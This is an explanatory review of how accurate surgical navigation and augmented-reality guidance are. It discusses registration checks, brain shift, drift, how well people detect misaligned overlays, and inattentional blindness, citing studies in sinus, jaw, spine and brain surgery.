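A check on one point cannot detect a rotation about that point. If the scan is turned by two degrees around the bridge of the nose, the cursor still lands exactly on the bridge of the nose, but a target 80 mm away is off by 2.8 mm. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, a white paper by experts in children's cancer surgery, calls this the lever effect. A check on two landmarks still misses rotations around the line between them. Adding a third landmark away from that line lets the check detect those too, at least if the surgeon can touch and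 read each point exactly.

Given the errors that Shamir and colleagues found in locating landmarks on patients, a surgeon who sees the cursor 1 mm away from a landmark has no reason to reject the registration. But the error elsewhere can be larger. Suppose a surgeon touches two landmarks 60 mm apart on the left and right of the face, and the cursor appears 1 mm too deep at one and 1 mm too shallow at the other. This fits a rotation of 1.9 degrees around a vertical axis midway between them, which moves a target 100 mm behind that midpoint 3.3 mm to the side. A third landmark on the chin would hardly move, because the chin is close to the axis. All three landmarks would then be accurate to within a millimetre, even though they don't lie in a line, and the target would still be more than 3 mm off.

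The remedy is to choose landmarks at different depths. In this example, a point in front of the ear, 75 mm to the side and 100 mm further back, would be off by 4.2 mm, which the surgeon has a much better chance of noticing. The best landmark would be next to the target. Sinus surgeons can often touch one by reaching bone deep in the head through the nose, but brain surgeons can't until they open the skull.

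The shape of the landmark also matters. When the probe rests on a smooth surface such as the forehead, the check tests only the direction into and out of the skin. The image could be shifted 4 mm sideways and the cursor would still appear on the surface. Touching a corner where two or three surfaces meet tests more than one direction. Soft organs are harder to check because they change shape while the model on the screen stays rigid, according to the white paper on children's cancer surgery. A mismatch on the liver may therefore not come from the registration, and a match at one point is weak evidence about the rest of the organ.

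### Judging an overlay by eye

Augmented reality offers a quicker version of the check. The system draws the landmarks over the surgeon's view of the patient, and the surgeon checks by eye whether they line up with the real ones. This covers several landmarks at once and doesn't require looking away from the patient, but it depends entirely on how well the surgeon can see a misalignment.

Condino and colleagues tested this with images from a real jaw operation, in which the surgeon cuts the upper jaw free along a planned line to reposition it. The surgeon wore a headset that overlaid the plan on the patient, and the system tracked the jaw through a splint fitted over the teeth. The researchers took well-aligned video frames from the headset and redrew the overlay with a known error, either a shift of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 mm along one axis or a rotation of 5.5, 10.5 or 15.5 degrees around one axis.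 The overlay showed either the front teeth, the edges of the gums around them, or the metal brackets that orthodontists glue to the teeth before such operations.

After some training, 36 people judged whether the alignment was correct in 114 of these images. Only 12 were doctors (jaw surgeons, neurosurgeons and dentists), and the other 24 were engineers and physicists. The researchers counted shifts of 1 mm or more, and the matching rotations, as errors that people should catch. By that standard, 72 images had errors and 42 were acceptable.

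The share of bad alignments that people caught (sensitivity) depended on what the overlay showed, with a median of 79.2% for brackets, 75% for gum edges and 60.4% for teeth. The share of acceptable alignments that people accepted (specificity) was 64.3% for teeth and 57.1% for brackets. Condino and colleagues suggest that the solid model of the teeth hides the real teeth, which makes people more inclined to believe that the two match. An outline leaves the anatomy visible, so it is probably better for checking alignment, even if a solid model looks more convincing.

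The specificity figures make participants look less accurate than they were. Of the 42 acceptable images, 36 contained a planted error of the smallest size, so many of the "false alarms" came from people who had seen a real but small misalignment. However, the researchers sized each rotation to move the edge of the tooth model, only about 5 mm from the centre, as far as the matching shift did. A rotation of 5.5 degrees counted as acceptable because it moves that edge by half a millimetre, but it produces an error of 2.9 mm at a point 30 mm from the axis.

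Some directions were much harder to judge than others. People nearly always noticed when the overlay had turned like a steering wheel, with a median sensitivity of 100%. When it had tipped forwards or backwards, the median was 50%. Shifts towards or away from the viewer were harder to see than shifts in other directions.

Depth errors are hard to see because they barely change an overlay's apparent size. An outline 40 mm wide, viewed from 400 mm away, looks about 2.4% smaller if it lies 10 mm too deep, a difference of half a millimetre at each edge. Using both eyes helps, but evidently not enough to make overlays reliable in depth. *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026), a study of tumour surgery with an augmented-reality display, reports that participants noticed only 1 to 2 mm of sideways misalignment at the tumour's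 outer margin but up to 1 cm of misalignment in depth at its deep margin.

An error in depth appears as a sideways shift when viewed from the side, so Condino and colleagues recommend using landmarks in two planes at right angles to each other. The people in their experiment saw only still images and couldn't move their heads, so a surgeon with a headset may do better. Condino and colleagues also advise surgeons to detect a badly seated splint mainly by feeling whether it engages with the teeth. A surgeon looking through a microscope can slide the overlay until it fits the anatomy, but this corrects the error only in the plane of view, not in depth, and *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* tells users to verify the result with the pointer afterwards.

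People did worse when they wore the headset themselves. In *The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment* (Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues, 2022), 12 people looked through a Microsoft HoloLens 2 at a model shoulder with a virtual shoulder socket drawn on it. They accepted or rejected 36 alignments and were right 58.33% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if good and bad alignments were equally common. The researchers compared a wireframe, a silhouette and a heatmap that coloured the model by the remaining registration error. Only the heatmap gave results clearly better than chance, but just 8.3% of the participants liked it best, compared with 50% for the wireframe. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display helps them catch errors.

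### Comparing an X-ray with the CT

Some navigation systems register the patient from X-rays taken during the operation. The computer uses the patient's CT scan to calculate what an X-ray from a given angle would look like, and adjusts the scan's position until the calculated X-ray matches the real one. Someone must then compare the two images and accept or reject the alignment before a needle or drill goes in. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have studied this decision in several experiments, none of which tested practising surgeons as a group.

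In the first study, *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Cho, Grupp and colleagues showed 22 people 12 X-rays of the pelvis with simulated misalignments of varying size. One display showed only the outline of the calculated X-ray. Another added circles around areas that might not match, and the third added arrows from the outline to features that might fit it better. With a fixed limit for acceptable error, people did best with the arrows and were right 65.1% of the time. When the researchers set a separate limit for each display, people did best with the circles and were right 70.4% of the time, which still left about three in ten decisions wrong. Both the circles and the arrows led to more correct decisions than the plain outline.

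One possible reason is that people look in the wrong places. In *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked the eyes of people with a background in medical imaging or image processing while they judged the same three kinds of display. Those who looked more often and for longer at the mismatched areas made smaller errors. How widely their gaze was spread over the image made no clear difference. The tracking failed for 12 of the 22 participants, so the result rests on ten people. It also doesn't establish that directing someone's gaze would improve their judgement, because careful people may both look longer and judge better.

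Because nobody can get hurt in such experiments, volunteers at a desk may not try as hard as a surgeon about to put a needle into a spine. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection. The researchers recruited 21 volunteers from a university, trained them in an office, and then either brought them back to the office or took them to a mock operating room with a draped model patient and a working robot. Each person judged six alignments of a single vertebra. When a volunteer accepted an alignment, the robot in the mock operating room moved as if to insert the needle, while in the office a message appeared on the screen. The researchers excluded three people whose answers about the setting didn't match where they had been, which left nine in each group, with an average age of 24.

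| Average result | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 57% |
| Specificity | 77% | 83% |
| Clicks on the display | 11.02 | 5.45 |
| Perceived impact of decisions (out of 5) | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| Rise in workload score since training | 16.57 | 7.59 |

The volunteers in the mock operating room clicked about twice as much, felt that their decisions mattered more and found the work more demanding. None of the differences in accuracy, sensitivity or specificity was statistically significant. With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that people become reliable once they take the task seriously. Volunteers accepted between 17% and 43% of the bad alignments, depending on whether sensitivity refers to bad alignments or to good ones, which the paper doesn't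 specify.

Experienced observers did better on a somewhat different task in the 1990s. In *Visual assessment of the accuracy of retrospective registration of MR and CT*, Fitzpatrick, Hill and colleagues (1998) showed two of them brain scans from five patients, with 14 misalignments of between 0 and 10 mm for each patient. The observers estimated the error in millimetres at five places around the head. They couldn't reliably tell whether an error was above or below 1 mm. For limits of 2 mm and higher, they judged correctly at least 80% of the time with two of the three inspection methods. However, they were comparing two detailed three-dimensional scans, which contain far more information than a flat X-ray, and they weren't working during an operation.

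Reviewing this work in 2026, Cho et al. conclude that people judge X-ray registrations better than chance but not well enough to verify them reliably. Software can't readily replace human checkers, since one automated check failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application its developers designed it for. Giving people an AI second opinion doesn't solve the problem either. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025), the five engineers who received one often failed to notice when the AI was wrong.

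### Estimates from real sinus surgery

Planting errors lets researchers count mistakes, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in ordinary operations. *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) reports 98 measurements from 20 patients who had sinus surgery with the TruDi navigation system, which is also named in injury reports to the US regulator. During each operation, the surgeon touched the tip of an instrument to at least one bony structure inside the nose, preferably two or three, and saved a screenshot.

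One fully trained surgeon later estimated the error from the pictures by comparing it with the known width of the instrument, such as the 1.4 mm probe. For comparison, the researchers replayed the system's logs and measured the distance from the recorded position of the tip to the nearest bone. The surgeon's estimates averaged 0.84 mm, and the log measurements averaged 0.93 mm. About 80% of the values were 1 mm or less by either method, but the largest measured error was 3 mm, twice what the researchers consider clinically acceptable.

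The surgeon therefore slightly overestimated the accuracy of the system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system's errors of about a millimetre are encouraging, since they are much smaller than those in the studies of brain surgery. The result is weaker evidence that surgeons can notice errors, because the surgeon made the estimates afterwards, without blood on the lens or an operation to finish, and similar averages don't prove that the two methods agreed on each picture. Both methods also relied on the distance to nearby bone. If the image had slid along a bony wall, the tip would still have appeared to touch it, so the true errors may have been larger.

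Registration was more accurate when a fully trained surgeon did it. The average error measured from the logs was 0.81 mm for fully trained surgeons and 1.5 mm for trainees. The trainees had traced more points on the face, an average of 315 compared with 266, so collecting more data didn't make up for poorer technique. However, only 20 of the 98 measurements came from trainees' registrations.

*Contour Map Point Distribution and Surgeon Experience Level Affect Accuracy* reports an earlier experiment on a model head, in which tracing the whole forehead instead of only its middle reduced the error from 1.68 to 1.09 mm. That improvement was larger than the difference between an experienced sinus surgeon, whose average error was 1.21 mm, and a trainee, whose average error was 1.54 mm. With only one person at each level of experience, the experiment is very weak evidence about the effect of experience,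 but the advice to trace widely fits what is known about how surface matching works.

It is less clear that experience helps people recognise a bad registration. In the jaw-surgery experiment, familiarity with augmented reality did not significantly affect sensitivity or specificity. Surgical experience is different, and a surgeon who has seen hundreds of sinuses may well notice a cursor in an implausible place. None of these experiments compared experienced surgeons with novices at spotting planted errors during an operation.

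### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose that 5 in every 100 alignments are off by a harmful amount, and that surgeons check them with the bracket overlay, which had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 57.1% in jaw surgery. By a rough estimate, they would catch 4 of the 5 bad alignments but also reject 41 of the 95 good ones. About 2% of the alignments that passed would be bad, compared with 5% before the check.

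The check therefore removes more than half of the risk, so it is well worth doing if it takes a few seconds. But only about one rejection in eleven would be justified. A team that repeated the registration each time and usually found nothing wrong might soon start to dismiss mismatches, which would also lower the check's sensitivity. The 5% is an assumption, and a surgeon who ignored the smallest mismatches would raise fewer false alarms.

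Errors are probably harder to catch in real operations than they were in the experiments. In the jaw-surgery test, nearly two-thirds of the images were bad, and everyone knew their job was to find them. In an operation, the surgeon expects the registration to be right, and it usually is. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on the mix of errors they showed, so nobody should assume that a sensitivity figure from a test applies in a hospital where bad alignments are rare.

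A surgeon who checks the alignment twice from the same angle will miss the same error in depth both times. If each look missed a fifth of bad alignments, two looks would miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but they would miss more when both looks share the same blind spot. A second look from the side, or a touch on a deeper landmark, can reveal an error in depth that the first look couldn't.

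A landmark check can expose a gross error, such as a registration that is 5 mm off at the point touched, and give reasonable confidence about the area close to several good landmarks. It cannot show that the guidance is accurate to a millimetre, or that it is accurate deep in the head when all the landmarks are on the face. The check is also valid only for the moment the surgeon makes it. If someone leans on the reference frame ten minutes later, the surgeon has to check again, and once the skull is open, the brain may have moved.

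## Noticing when the images no longer match the brain

A landmark check on the skull can be accurate even when the brain inside has moved by several millimetres. Surgeons call this movement and deformation brain shift. The scan still fits the bone, so the cursor lands correctly on the bridge of the nose, but the tumour is no longer where the monitor shows it.

### Why the brain moves

In a closed skull, the brain floats in cerebrospinal fluid, which supports much of its weight. When the surgeon opens the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, some of the fluid drains away and gravity pulls the tissue down. *Models and tissue mimics for brain shift simulations* describes this loss of buoyancy as the main cause of brain shift. Swelling also pushes the brain outwards, and retractors push it aside. Removing the tumour leaves a hole whose walls can fall in.

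Fluid loss can make the guidance useless within moments. *Epilepsy surgery, vision, and driving* describes operations in which surgeons used navigation to reach a fluid-filled chamber in the temporal lobe. Fluid then leaked out, and the brain shifted so much that they could no longer use the navigation.

The brain also moves a little in an unopened head. *In vivo measurement of human brain material properties under quasi-static loading* found that changing posture alone moved deep structures by about 1 mm. If a patient lies face up in the scanner and face down on the operating table, the guidance may therefore start with a small error that registering the skull cannot remove.

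### How far it moves

*Postimaging brain distortion* (Dorward, 1998) used a navigation system to measure brain shift in 48 operations, correcting for registration error with the mismatch at the bone surface. On average, the brain's surface had moved 4.6 mm after the surgeon opened the dura and 6.7 mm by the end of the operation. The deep edge of the tumour moved 5.1 mm, so the images were not much more reliable for deep targets. Shifts were smaller in operations at the skull base.

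Individual patients can differ greatly from the averages. Nimsky (2000), in *Quantification of, visualization of, and compensation for brain shift*, used MRI during surgery on 64 patients and found surface movements of up to 24 mm. The deep edge of the tumour moved more than 3 mm in 66% of cases. Swelling and a large tumour on the scan make a big shift more likely, according to Dorward, but the surgeon can't tell from them where a particular structure has moved.

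The direction of brain shift is also hard to predict. For *Serial Intraoperative MR Imaging of Brain Shift* (2001), Nabavi, Black and colleagues scanned 25 patients at least four times each during surgery. Before the surgeons removed any tumour, the brain surface sank in 20 patients, bulged outwards in four, and did not move measurably in one, who had previously had radiation therapy. As the surgeons removed tissue, the tissue underneath bore less weight and expanded back towards the opening. In 13 patients, brain volume increased between the end of the removal and the last scan. A surgeon therefore can't estimate the brain's position halfway through an operation by taking the midpoint between two scans.

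Because the brain's surface and deeper tissue can move in opposite directions, a correction that looks right at the surface may increase the error deeper down. Suppose the surface has sunk 8 mm and the floor of the cavity has risen 3 mm. If the surgeon slides the whole image down by 8 mm to match the visible surface, the error there disappears, but the error at the floor grows from 3 to 11 mm. Sliding the image down by 2.5 mm keeps the larger of the two errors as small as possible, but still leaves an error of 5.5 mm at both places.

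An ordinary navigation system can't detect any of this, because it doesn't track the brain and treats everything inside the head as rigid. The old scan on the monitor stays as sharp in the fifth hour as it was in the first. Nabavi and colleagues write that the changes accumulate and "remain unrecognized by the navigational systems".

### Telling brain shift from drift

Navigation can also lose accuracy through drift, for instance when the head slips in its clamp, even if the brain hasn't moved. *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy* (Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues, 2013) reports measurements of drift in 55 consecutive patients. After registration, the average error at the bridge of the nose was 2.9 mm. The team then repeatedly checked a point on the head clamp and a point on the skull. Neither point moves with the brain, so the additional errors they found were separate from brain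 shift.

| Step or time | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attaching the surgical drapes | 2.7 mm |
| Attaching the skin retractors | 1.2 mm |
| Opening the skull | 1.0 mm |
| Installing a ring for instruments | 0.5 mm |
| Overall, after 30 minutes of surgery | 1.3 mm |
| Overall, after 5.5 hours of surgery | 4.4 mm |

The largest loss of accuracy from a single step came when staff attached the drapes, before the first cut. A landmark check immediately after registration is too early to catch this loss, so the team should repeat it once the drapes are on. The rise in error over time is less certain, because the last figure comes only from long operations, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

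Drift and brain shift can add up or partly cancel out. With 4.4 mm of drift and 6.7 mm of brain shift, the cursor would be 11.1 mm off if both pointed the same way and 2.3 mm off if they pointed in opposite directions. In the second case, a surgeon who corrected only the drift would make the error at the brain's surface larger.

To tell whether the alignment has drifted or the brain has moved, the surgeon can touch a fixed point on the skull, such as a small mark drilled at the edge of the opening while the alignment was still good. If the cursor misses the mark, the alignment has drifted, and the team can restore it. If the cursor hits the mark but misses a vessel on the surface of the brain, the brain has moved, and registering the skull again won't help. Many researchers, including Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues (2021) in *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors*, call both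 problems "brain shift", which makes it harder to see which one a remedy corrects.

Spetzger, Hubbe and colleagues (2002), in *Error Analysis in Cranial Neuronavigation*, reviewed ten years of experience with three early navigation systems, one mechanical and two optical, and counted 108 failures in 874 procedures (12.4%). They divided the causes into machine errors (software or hardware faults) and human errors (poor handling of the system), and concluded that human errors played the main role. Many of those errors may have as much to do with design as with carelessness, since the design of a reference frame affects how easily someone can knock it by accident.

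A hospital in Houston later reported far fewer problems. In *Computer-Assisted Cranial Surgery Navigation Accuracy*, Morris, Tai and colleagues recorded five in 259 cranial operations (1.9%), although their poster gives the rate as 1.3%. The team had saved checkpoints (reference points recorded while the alignment was good) in three of the five cases and used them to restore accuracy in two. Both counts include only the problems that somebody recognised. Stieglitz and colleagues measured every patient and found an average accuracy loss of several millimetres, so a low rate of reported problems may partly mean that few people were checking.

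### Whether surgeons notice

Surgeons know about brain shift. Stieglitz and colleagues began their study because many surgeons had the impression that the guidance became less accurate during operations. But a surgeon who knows this may still be unable to tell how far the guidance is off in a particular patient. Knowing about the problem may also not be enough to prevent errors, since the students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions even though they knew their aid was fallible.

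The shift is easiest to notice at the surface, where the surgeon can see the folds and vessels and compare them with the scan. Surgeons also use such features to follow a target deeper in the brain, and *Models and tissue mimics for brain shift simulations* reports that they try to use their experience to compensate for the shift. Inside a tumour, there may be no recognisable feature nearby, so following the screen there isn't necessarily automation bias. The term is a better fit if an ultrasound machine is available and the surgeon doesn't use it.

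The studies that measured brain shift did not record whether the surgeons had already noticed it. A review by Gerard and colleagues includes some indirect evidence from a German hospital. In operations on slow-growing brain tumours, surgeons there missed the target in 5 of 19 cases without ultrasound and in none of 15 with it. This suggests that experience did not always make up for outdated images. But the comparison was small and retrospective. If ultrasound had made no difference, chance alone would still have put all five misses in the group without it about 4% of the time.

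A second source of information can reveal the mismatch. *Combined Application of Sodium Fluorescein and Neuronavigation Techniques* compared navigation with a fluorescent dye that marks tumour tissue. The two disagreed more often in the upper part of the brain than in the brainstem, and its authors took this as a sign that navigation is less reliable in the upper part. Such a disagreement gives the surgeon a reason to stop and check, though it doesn't prove that the navigation is wrong.

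### One tumour removal

During an operation in Mumbai, the usefulness of the old scan changed from step to step. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the patient, a 31-year-old woman with seizures and right-sided weakness. Her tumour lay in the left frontal lobe, touching the area that controls movement. At the back, it reached the corticospinal tract, the bundle of nerve fibres that carries movement commands to the spinal cord. The surgeons wanted to remove as much tumour as possible without cutting the tract, which they had mapped with MRI beforehand.

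The preoperative scan is most useful before the surgeon opens the skull. If the registration has passed its checks, the surgeon can use the scan to choose the position and size of the opening and the route to the tumour. Some hospitals use navigation for little else. *General-Purpose B-Mode Intraoperative Ultrasonography in Perirolandic Brain Metastasis Surgery* describes a team that used navigation to plan the opening and orient itself at the start, then relied on a portable ultrasound machine that wasn't connected to the navigation system.

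After the bone is removed and before the dura is opened, the scan may still be a good guide, but the surgeon should check it. In the Mumbai operation, ultrasound at this stage already showed a mismatch with the MRI, and the team corrected it.

Once the dura is open, the scan can help the surgeon decide where to enter the brain, especially if the surgeon matches the pattern of folds and vessels instead of trusting the cursor to the millimetre. The Mumbai team found that its earlier correction still held at this stage.

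During the removal, the old scan still shows which structures lie near the tumour, for instance that the tract runs behind it. It can no longer show how many millimetres of tissue separate the instrument from those structures. According to *Perspectives in Intraoperative Diagnostics of Human Gliomas*, it is impossible to determine the inner border of a tumour from such a scan. As the Mumbai surgeons approached the tract, they stimulated the tissue electrically and watched for muscle responses, a test that doesn't depend on the scan.

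At the end of the operation, the scan taken before surgery can't show whether any tumour remains, because it still shows the whole tumour in place. When the Mumbai team laid a new ultrasound image over the MRI, the tract appeared in the middle of the cavity, where there was no tissue left. After the software realigned the images, the tract appeared at the edge of the cavity. Electrical stimulation at that edge produced muscle responses, and an MRI after the operation showed the tract intact there.

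Relying on the uncorrected image would have been dangerous, because the edge would have looked like a safe place to remove more tissue. The old MRI alone would not have revealed the contradiction, since it showed no cavity. This is a single case, published to demonstrate a technique, so it can't show how often such a correction works.

Ille, Schwendner and colleagues (2021), in *Tractography for Subcortical Resection of Gliomas Is Highly Accurate*, disagree that the problem is usually this serious. They used MRI during surgery to update maps of nerve tracts and concluded that the maps from before surgery had stayed highly accurate. The two results are compatible if shifts vary as much between patients as Nimsky found. But a surgeon with only the old map can't tell whether a particular patient's tracts have shifted much, which is a good reason to stimulate the tissue before cutting close to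 a tract.

### Updating the images and the errors that remain

The easiest remedy is to repeat the landmark check on both the bone and the surface of the brain, but this can't test the position of anything the surgeon hasn't yet exposed.

Ultrasound can show tissue below the surface. The surgeon holds a tracked probe against the brain, so the system can place the new picture at the right position on the old MRI. The software used in Mumbai then finds a single rotation and shift that line the two up, and moves the MRI and everything drawn on it by the same amount. This works well when the whole picture is off in the same way, but it can't correct a change of shape. Gerard and colleagues list the results of a study by Riva and colleagues, who measured the error at anatomical landmarks at three stages:

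| Stage | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dura closed | 5.9 mm | 2.7 mm |
| Dura open | 6.2 mm | 4.2 mm |
| Tumour removed | 7.5 mm | 6.7 mm |

The correction reduced the error by more than half at the start of the tumour removal but by only about a tenth at the end, when the surgeon is searching for remaining tumour. A corrected image could therefore still mislead a surgeon badly. At that stage, it makes more sense to look at the ultrasound image itself than at the old MRI shifted to fit it. However, ultrasound images depend on the operator's skill, and *Shining a light on brain tumors* warns that swollen tissue can look like tumour.

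MRI during surgery gives a much more complete picture. Nimsky loaded new scans into the navigation system in 14 patients and found that this restored its accuracy. But the equipment is expensive, and few hospitals have it. Most scanners also interrupt the operation, although the open scanner Nabavi and colleagues used took just under four minutes per scan and let two surgeons stand beside the patient. The new scan, too, becomes outdated as soon as the surgeon resumes removing tissue.

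Deformation models use a few measurements to estimate how the inside of the brain has moved. The model in Zhuang, Liu and colleagues' *A Sparse Intraoperative Data-Driven Biomechanical Model to Compensate for Brain Shift*, which covers 11 patients, treats the brain as an elastic solid divided into many small elements. A laser scanner measures the exposed surface of the brain during surgery. The computer moves the model's surface to match, calculates how the interior would follow, and adjusts the MRI taken before surgery to fit the result.

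Corrections are weakest where they infer movement inside the brain from movement at its surface. *Measurement and analysis of brain deformation during neurosurgery* (2003) found that surface movement does not always predict movement at the tumour. Models that also use measurements from inside the brain have more information, but their accuracy still depends on how they estimate movement between the measured points. In one study that Gerard and colleagues summarise, smooth interpolation between matched points raised the average error at hand-picked landmarks from 3.1 to 3.6 mm. A warped image looks just as convincing when the correction has made it less accurate.

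Researchers now hope that machine learning will do better. In a public competition, teams match MRI scans from before surgery to ultrasound scans taken after tissue has been removed. According to *Learn2Reg 2024* (2025), this is difficult because the two kinds of image look different and surgery has changed the brain. A conventional program, NiftyReg, won the 2024 round with an average error of 2.87 mm, ahead of every entry that used machine learning. *Unsupervised MR-US Multimodal Image Registration with Multilevel Correlation Pyramidal Optimization* (2026) describes the leading method of the 2025 round, which also relies heavily on optimising the match for each patient.

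Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues (2026), in *What neurosurgeons need to see*, tested whether AI could make the matching easier by first turning the ultrasound into an artificial MRI. They measured the error at 215 landmarks in 14 patients, deliberately including difficult places near the cavity. The average error was 6.27 mm without correction, 5.85 mm with NiftyReg alone, and 5.86 mm with the AI steps added. The improvement over no correction was statistically significant, but 0.4 mm would hardly change what a surgeon does. The process took about eight and a half minutes per patient, and the brain can move again in that time.

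Cepeda and colleagues see the image itself as the main benefit. An old MRI can't show a cavity that didn't exist when the patient was scanned, however well software warps it. Their system therefore shows the artificial MRI in the area covered by the ultrasound and the patient's old MRI around it. The surgeon sees a familiar-looking image that includes the cavity and possibly some remaining tumour.

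An artificial MRI may show anatomy that the patient doesn't have, which is a different risk from that of an old MRI, where the anatomy is real but in the wrong place. Surgeons know that ultrasound is grainy and hard to read, so they may be more cautious with it than with a clean image generated from the same data. The system maps where the AI is less certain, but Cepeda and colleagues caution that the map doesn't show a calibrated probability of error. They tested the images on stored scans, so the effect on surgeons' decisions is unknown.

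### Whether patients benefit

The evidence for navigation that relies only on scans taken before surgery is mixed. *The Neurosurgeon's Armamentarium for Gliomas*, a 2021 review, found only one randomised trial. The navigation group had no less tumour left than the control group, and its median survival was shorter. By contrast, *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* cites a study across several hospitals in which surgeons removed the whole visible tumour in 56% of patients with navigation and 35.5% without it, and patients in the navigation group had 79% fewer new neurological problems. That study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how accessible the tumours were.

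Updating the images seems to help surgeons remove more tumour. *Shining a light on brain tumors* cites a 2024 meta-analysis, which included a randomised trial, in which surgeons completely removed fast-growing gliomas more often with ultrasound than with navigation alone. Pooled randomised trials of MRI during surgery found a significant improvement for slow-growing gliomas but not for fast-growing ones. Nobody has yet shown that patients with slow-growing gliomas live longer as a result.

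These trials can't separate the effect of correcting the guidance from that of showing leftover tumour. A new scan does both, so a surgeon may see and remove a remaining piece without noticing that the old images were wrong. A retrospective comparison in the review by Gerard and colleagues suggests that the format of the image also matters. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in 22 of 26 patients when they had ultrasound matched to the MRI, but in only 6 of 19 when they had ultrasound alone. The researchers credited the difference mainly to the quality of the MRI images and to surgeons being more comfortable with them.

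## Watching the patient while an overlay is on the screen

Even a perfectly aligned overlay can contribute to an injury, because a surgeon following it may miss something else in the picture. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video of players passing a basketball and count the passes made by those in white. About half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

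Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, searched for experiments on this effect in medical settings and found 14 papers. Only four concern augmented reality in surgery, and their results conflict on whether overlays make the problem worse.

### How a correct overlay can hide a problem

An overlay marks only some structures, so the surgeon tends to look at those. In laboratory experiments, people more often notice an unexpected object if it resembles the things they are following. For example, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. A surgeon steering towards a brightly coloured outline may therefore be less likely to notice a pale nerve in an unexpected place.

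A solid overlay can also cover tissue. This isn't inattentional blindness, because nobody could have seen what was underneath. More transparent graphics would largely solve it. Clutter is a milder form of the same problem, since every extra line covers some of the anatomy. But transparency may not help surgeons whose attention is elsewhere, because what they missed was already visible.

Inattentional blindness differs from following a misaligned overlay, which is a commission error that better registration would prevent. Better registration does not help a surgeon who overlooks a loose screw next to a correctly drawn artery. Inattentional blindness and automation bias can overlap, though. A surgeon who stops looking for danger because the overlay seems to show all of it, and then misses a problem, has made an omission error.

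### The screw and the optic nerve

An experiment on a cadaver made surgeons take this problem seriously. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), Dixon, Daly and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target point. They randomly assigned 17 to the ordinary endoscope video and 15 to the same video with outlines of important anatomy drawn on it. The participants had not been told about two things close to the target, a metal screw and an optic nerve that hung down into the sinus, where an instrument could injure it.

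| Result | Ordinary view (17 people) | Overlay (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the optic nerve | 7 (41%) | 0 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 (41%) | 1 (7%) |
| Noticed at least one of them | 12 (71%) | 1 (7%) |
| Median distance from the target | 4.13 mm | 2.10 mm |

All four differences were statistically significant. The researchers also timed the task, but their summary of the results reports an advantage for the overlay only in accuracy. The overlay halved the typical error at the target, but nearly everyone who used it missed both hazards.

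The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, and zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The counts also depend on how the researchers asked. They began by asking whether people had noticed anything unusual, and only 4 of the 32 reported something. They ended by asking about the screw by name. That leading question can prompt people to say yes, and nobody asks it during a real operation.

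Hults and colleagues object to the use of two hazards because someone who spots the screw may start looking for other oddities, and then the nerve is no longer unexpected. This is a fair objection to the separate counts for each hazard, but it hardly affects the count of people who noticed at least one, because the first one they noticed was still unexpected. Judging by the table, only two people in the ordinary group noticed both, so noticing one rarely led to noticing the other.

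A bigger limitation is that the ordinary group had no guidance at all, so the experiment can't separate the effect of drawing guidance on the video from the effect of having any guidance. The nerve result is also open to some doubt because, according to Hults and colleagues, the outlines included the optic nerves. Some people may have relied on the drawing to locate the nerve, which would be closer to automation bias than to inattentional blindness. This explanation doesn't apply to the screw, which wasn't part of the drawing.

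### Guidance on the video or beside it

In a 2014 follow-up, which Hults and colleagues summarise, Dixon's group gave guidance to all 50 participants this time. Half saw it as an overlay on the endoscope video, and the other half saw the plain video with the guidance on a second monitor. The researchers again included the screw and the displaced nerve.

In the overlay group, 8 of 25 people noticed the screw, compared with 15 of 25 in the group with two monitors. Only one person, in the overlay group, noticed the nerve, perhaps because it stood out less than in the first experiment. The overlay no longer made navigation more accurate, which suggests that the earlier gain came from having guidance rather than from where it appeared.

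The result for the screw is suggestive at best. By a standard test for small samples, a gap at least this wide would appear about 9% of the time even if placement made no difference. Ten of the 25 people with a plain video also missed the screw, so moving the guidance to another monitor doesn't remove the problem.

*Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery* (Marcus, Pratt and colleagues, 2015) compared five set-ups on a model head. Fifty novices, ten per set-up, had to find an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) at the base of the brain. The researchers had also left a surgical clip in view, and nine of the ten novices without guidance noticed it. Four of ten noticed it in each of the groups that had scan images on a separate screen, a wire-mesh overlay, or a partly transparent overlay shown on demand. Two of ten noticed it with a solid overlay that was always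 on.

Guidance of any kind made the novices faster. Together, the guided groups noticed the clip far less often (14 of 40) than the unguided group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could more easily explain the differences among the guided groups. Marcus and colleagues conclude that wire mesh and on-demand overlays reduce inattentional blindness compared with a solid one, but that conclusion is based on two people in each group. The experiment is better evidence that guidance in general takes attention away from the patient than that overlays are especially bad.

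### An experiment in which the overlay made no difference

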